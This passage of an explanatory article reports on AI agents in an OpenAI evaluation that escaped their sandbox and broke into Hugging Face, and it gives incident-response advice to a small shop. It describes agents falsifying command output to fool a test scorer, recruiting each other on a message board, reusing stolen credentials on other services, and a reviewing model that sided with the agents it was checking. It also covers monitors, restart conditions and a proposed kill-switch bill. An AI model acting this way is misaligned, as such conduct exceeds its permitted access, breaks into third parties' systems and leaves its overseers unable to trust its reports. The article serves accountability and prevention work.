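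An agent's log may also be wrong. METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, sent three researchers to OpenAI for six days to study the agents' behaviour. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that agents had falsified command output in at least 96 of about 1,300 transcripts, or roughly 7%. However, OpenAI's technical report says that none of the falsification attempts OpenAI observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors ultimately receive.

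These statements are hard to reconcile. OpenAI may mean that its logs accurately recorded what each command returned, but a reader would still have seen false output. The practical effect was small, since all the falsifications METR found were obvious tests, and the steps that set them up remained visible in the transcripts. METR can't rule out having missed subtler ones. Greenblatt (2026), one of the investigators, adds in a summary that the agents rarely seemed to be trying to deceive people and were mostly trying to fool the test's automatic scorer.

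The shop can check the agent's log for false entries by comparing it with records the agent can't reach, such as the connection list kept by a proxy on the host.

### Telling those affected

Hugging Face discovered the intrusion itself. OpenAI contacted the company on 17 July, but only as a customer asking whether its own data was safe. Three days later, OpenAI's staff found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored on another company's service. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of those credentials while responding to the intrusion, which helped show that the two companies were investigating the same incident.

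OpenAI then went public within a day, and it was right to do so before it knew the full extent of the damage. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reports that Hugging Face's chief executive praised OpenAI's cooperation. A week later, OpenAI added that the agents had used exposed credentials to enter four accounts on four other services during the incident.

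The shop's first message should say what the agent reached and when, which credentials the recipient should replace, and what the shop still doesn't know. An explanation of the cause can follow. The message might go to customers, the payment provider or the owner of an outside service, depending on what the agent reached. The engineer should also tell the model's developer.

### Finding the cause

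Impossible tasks were an important cause. ExploitGym's 898 tasks included 198 that no OpenAI model had solved before the incident. These made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed on the message board, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up there as one that a model had solved. OpenAI also found that agents with larger reasoning budgets were more likely to join the message board.

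The agents' motive took longer to understand. OpenAI's first disclosure said they broke into Hugging Face to get the test's solutions. METR read the agents' messages and reasoning and concluded that the agents mainly wanted to learn how the scorer worked. They had already found a way to produce the right answers, but they believed the scorer would check how they had got them. It didn't, so they could have submitted those answers for full marks. OpenAI's August account also describes this mistake, but still calls looking up solutions a primary driver. The motive matters for prevention because protecting the solutions better wouldn't have stopped agents that could already produce the right answers.

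**Missing safeguards** were another cause, and OpenAI has published two retrospective estimates of how much they would have helped.

First, the models' tendency to compromise infrastructure could fall more than 100-fold with the harness and system prompt (the standing instructions) of OpenAI's public products. OpenAI designed this test after the incident and calls the experiments preliminary, and "could" suggests a best case. If each agent had acted independently, a hundredfold reduction would have left about seven of the roughly 700 that joined the attack. But the agents recruited one another, and a single agent started the main message board, so a few might still have been enough to start the attack.

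The second estimate is that OpenAI's chain-of-thought monitors, which weren't running on these evaluations, would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. The estimate is for the late-August system, after OpenAI had used the incident to improve its detection of this kind of behaviour, so it doesn't show what the July version would have caught. Someone would also have had to act on the alert, and on 27 June the staff who received one let the run continue.

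METR and Redwood didn't test either estimate, because their agreement with OpenAI excluded OpenAI's safeguards and response. They do provide independent evidence of the incident's scale. About 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. Of the 533 agents that were on the board for at least four hours before the attack, over 90% joined the attack. METR took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models for the work, and OpenAI could remove non-public information from the report. METR says that OpenAI removed nothing important to the report's conclusions, except where the report notes it.

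The investigators had to rely on AI to read most of the transcripts, and they used GPT-5.6 Sol, which had taken part in the attack. It often adopted the viewpoint of the agent it was reviewing. In one case, it failed to make clear that a code change an agent had submitted was malicious. METR couldn't rule out that the model had lied in some of its analysis. As with monitoring, the shop should use another developer's model to read the logs, and a person should check the important passages directly.

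### Deciding who may restart

OpenAI's response on 5 July dealt with the weaknesses its staff had found, but it didn't change the agents' habit of looking for new ones or remove the impossible tasks that encouraged it. Evaluations resumed on 7 July, and by 00:06 UTC the agents had reached the internet again by a different route.

The decision to restart should therefore depend on more than closing the gap. For the shop, reasonable conditions would be:

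1. The engineer can explain why the agent crossed the limit, or has removed the access that made it dangerous.
2. The old credentials no longer work, and the new run starts from a clean snapshot.
3. The same task, repeated in a sealed sandbox, doesn't produce the same behaviour in several attempts.
4. The monitor can detect what happened last time.
5. Someone who isn't waiting for the result approves the restart.

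The colleague who reviews the shop's patches could make that decision. If the first condition isn't met, the engineer can fix the refund bug by hand, which would probably take an afternoon.

OpenAI has promised clearer rules about who can stop a run and who can approve restarting it. It now requires chain-of-thought monitoring in all training and evaluations where a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools. It is also moving risky work into more isolated sandboxes, building a way to stop every evaluation of a given type at once, and training models to stop safely when a task is broken. In late August, several of these changes were still under development, and OpenAI's largest planned training run was still on hold.

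### An accident in ordinary use

Most operators are more likely to face a simple accident, like those in the study of agents damaging files. Suppose the shop lets an agent tidy its live database, and at 11 a.m. the agent deletes current orders instead of old test orders.

The engineer should cut off the agent's access first, because an agent that notices its mistake may try to repair it and overwrite data that is still recoverable. The engineer should then copy the damaged database before restoring the last backup. If the backup ran at 2 a.m., the damage happened at 11 a.m., and the shop takes 40 orders an hour, the restored database will be missing 360 orders. The engineer can rebuild most of them from the payment provider's records, and the shop should tell customers whose orders are late.

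| | Deleted order database | Hugging Face incident |
|---|---|---|
| How the agent got access | The shop gave it | It got past security controls |
| How quickly the damage happened | Seconds | Days |
| Most useful precautions | Narrow permissions and a tested backup | Isolation, monitoring and an early pause |
| Hardest question afterwards | What did the request authorise? | What did about 1,200 agents do? |

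A 30-minute rule would be useless against the deletion itself. The shop has to prevent that with a login that can't delete orders.

### Incidents at other companies

METR notes that agents from companies other than OpenAI have also set up improvised message boards, and refers to an AI Security Institute incident report on unsanctioned behaviour during cybersecurity testing. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR has documented 44 incidents in which major developers' agents acted against their users' intentions, escaped test environments or faked results.

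We can't tell from that count how often agents misbehave, because nobody knows how many incidents went unnoticed or unpublished. METR wants companies to track incidents systematically, and independent researchers to lead or review the investigations of the worst ones. It also wants those researchers to be able to run the models involved and analyse their training data. Its own investigators couldn't run the experimental model because OpenAI had blocked access to it after the incident.

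### The proposed AI Kill Switch Act

US Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) on 23 July, two days after OpenAI's disclosure. The bill is not law, and Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reports that it was still in the House Homeland Security Committee in late November. Lieu wants Congress to pass it before the current session ends in early January.

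The bill would require covered companies to be able to stop or shut down their systems, and to report serious incidents to the Department of Homeland Security within 15 days. The department could then order a slowdown or shutdown. Fines could reach $2 million a day, or $20 million for defying an emergency order. The shop would have no duties under the bill, which would cover only systems that cost more than $100 million in computing to train and, if offered to others, earned the company at least $500 million in the previous year.

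The bill might not have covered the Hugging Face break-in that preceded it. It excludes incidents during "red-teaming or other structured testing" and applies to systems that a company offers to others, but the break-in began inside a test and mostly involved an unreleased model. The exclusion is reasonable for behaviour that stays inside a test, since testers deliberately provoke dangerous behaviour and shouldn't have to report every success. The bill would be stronger if the exclusion explicitly ended once agents leave the test and enter another company's servers, because that reason no longer applies.

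Fifteen days is also a long time compared with how quickly the agents act. If the fifteen days had started with the alert on 27 June, OpenAI's report would have been due on 12 July, the day after the break-in began.
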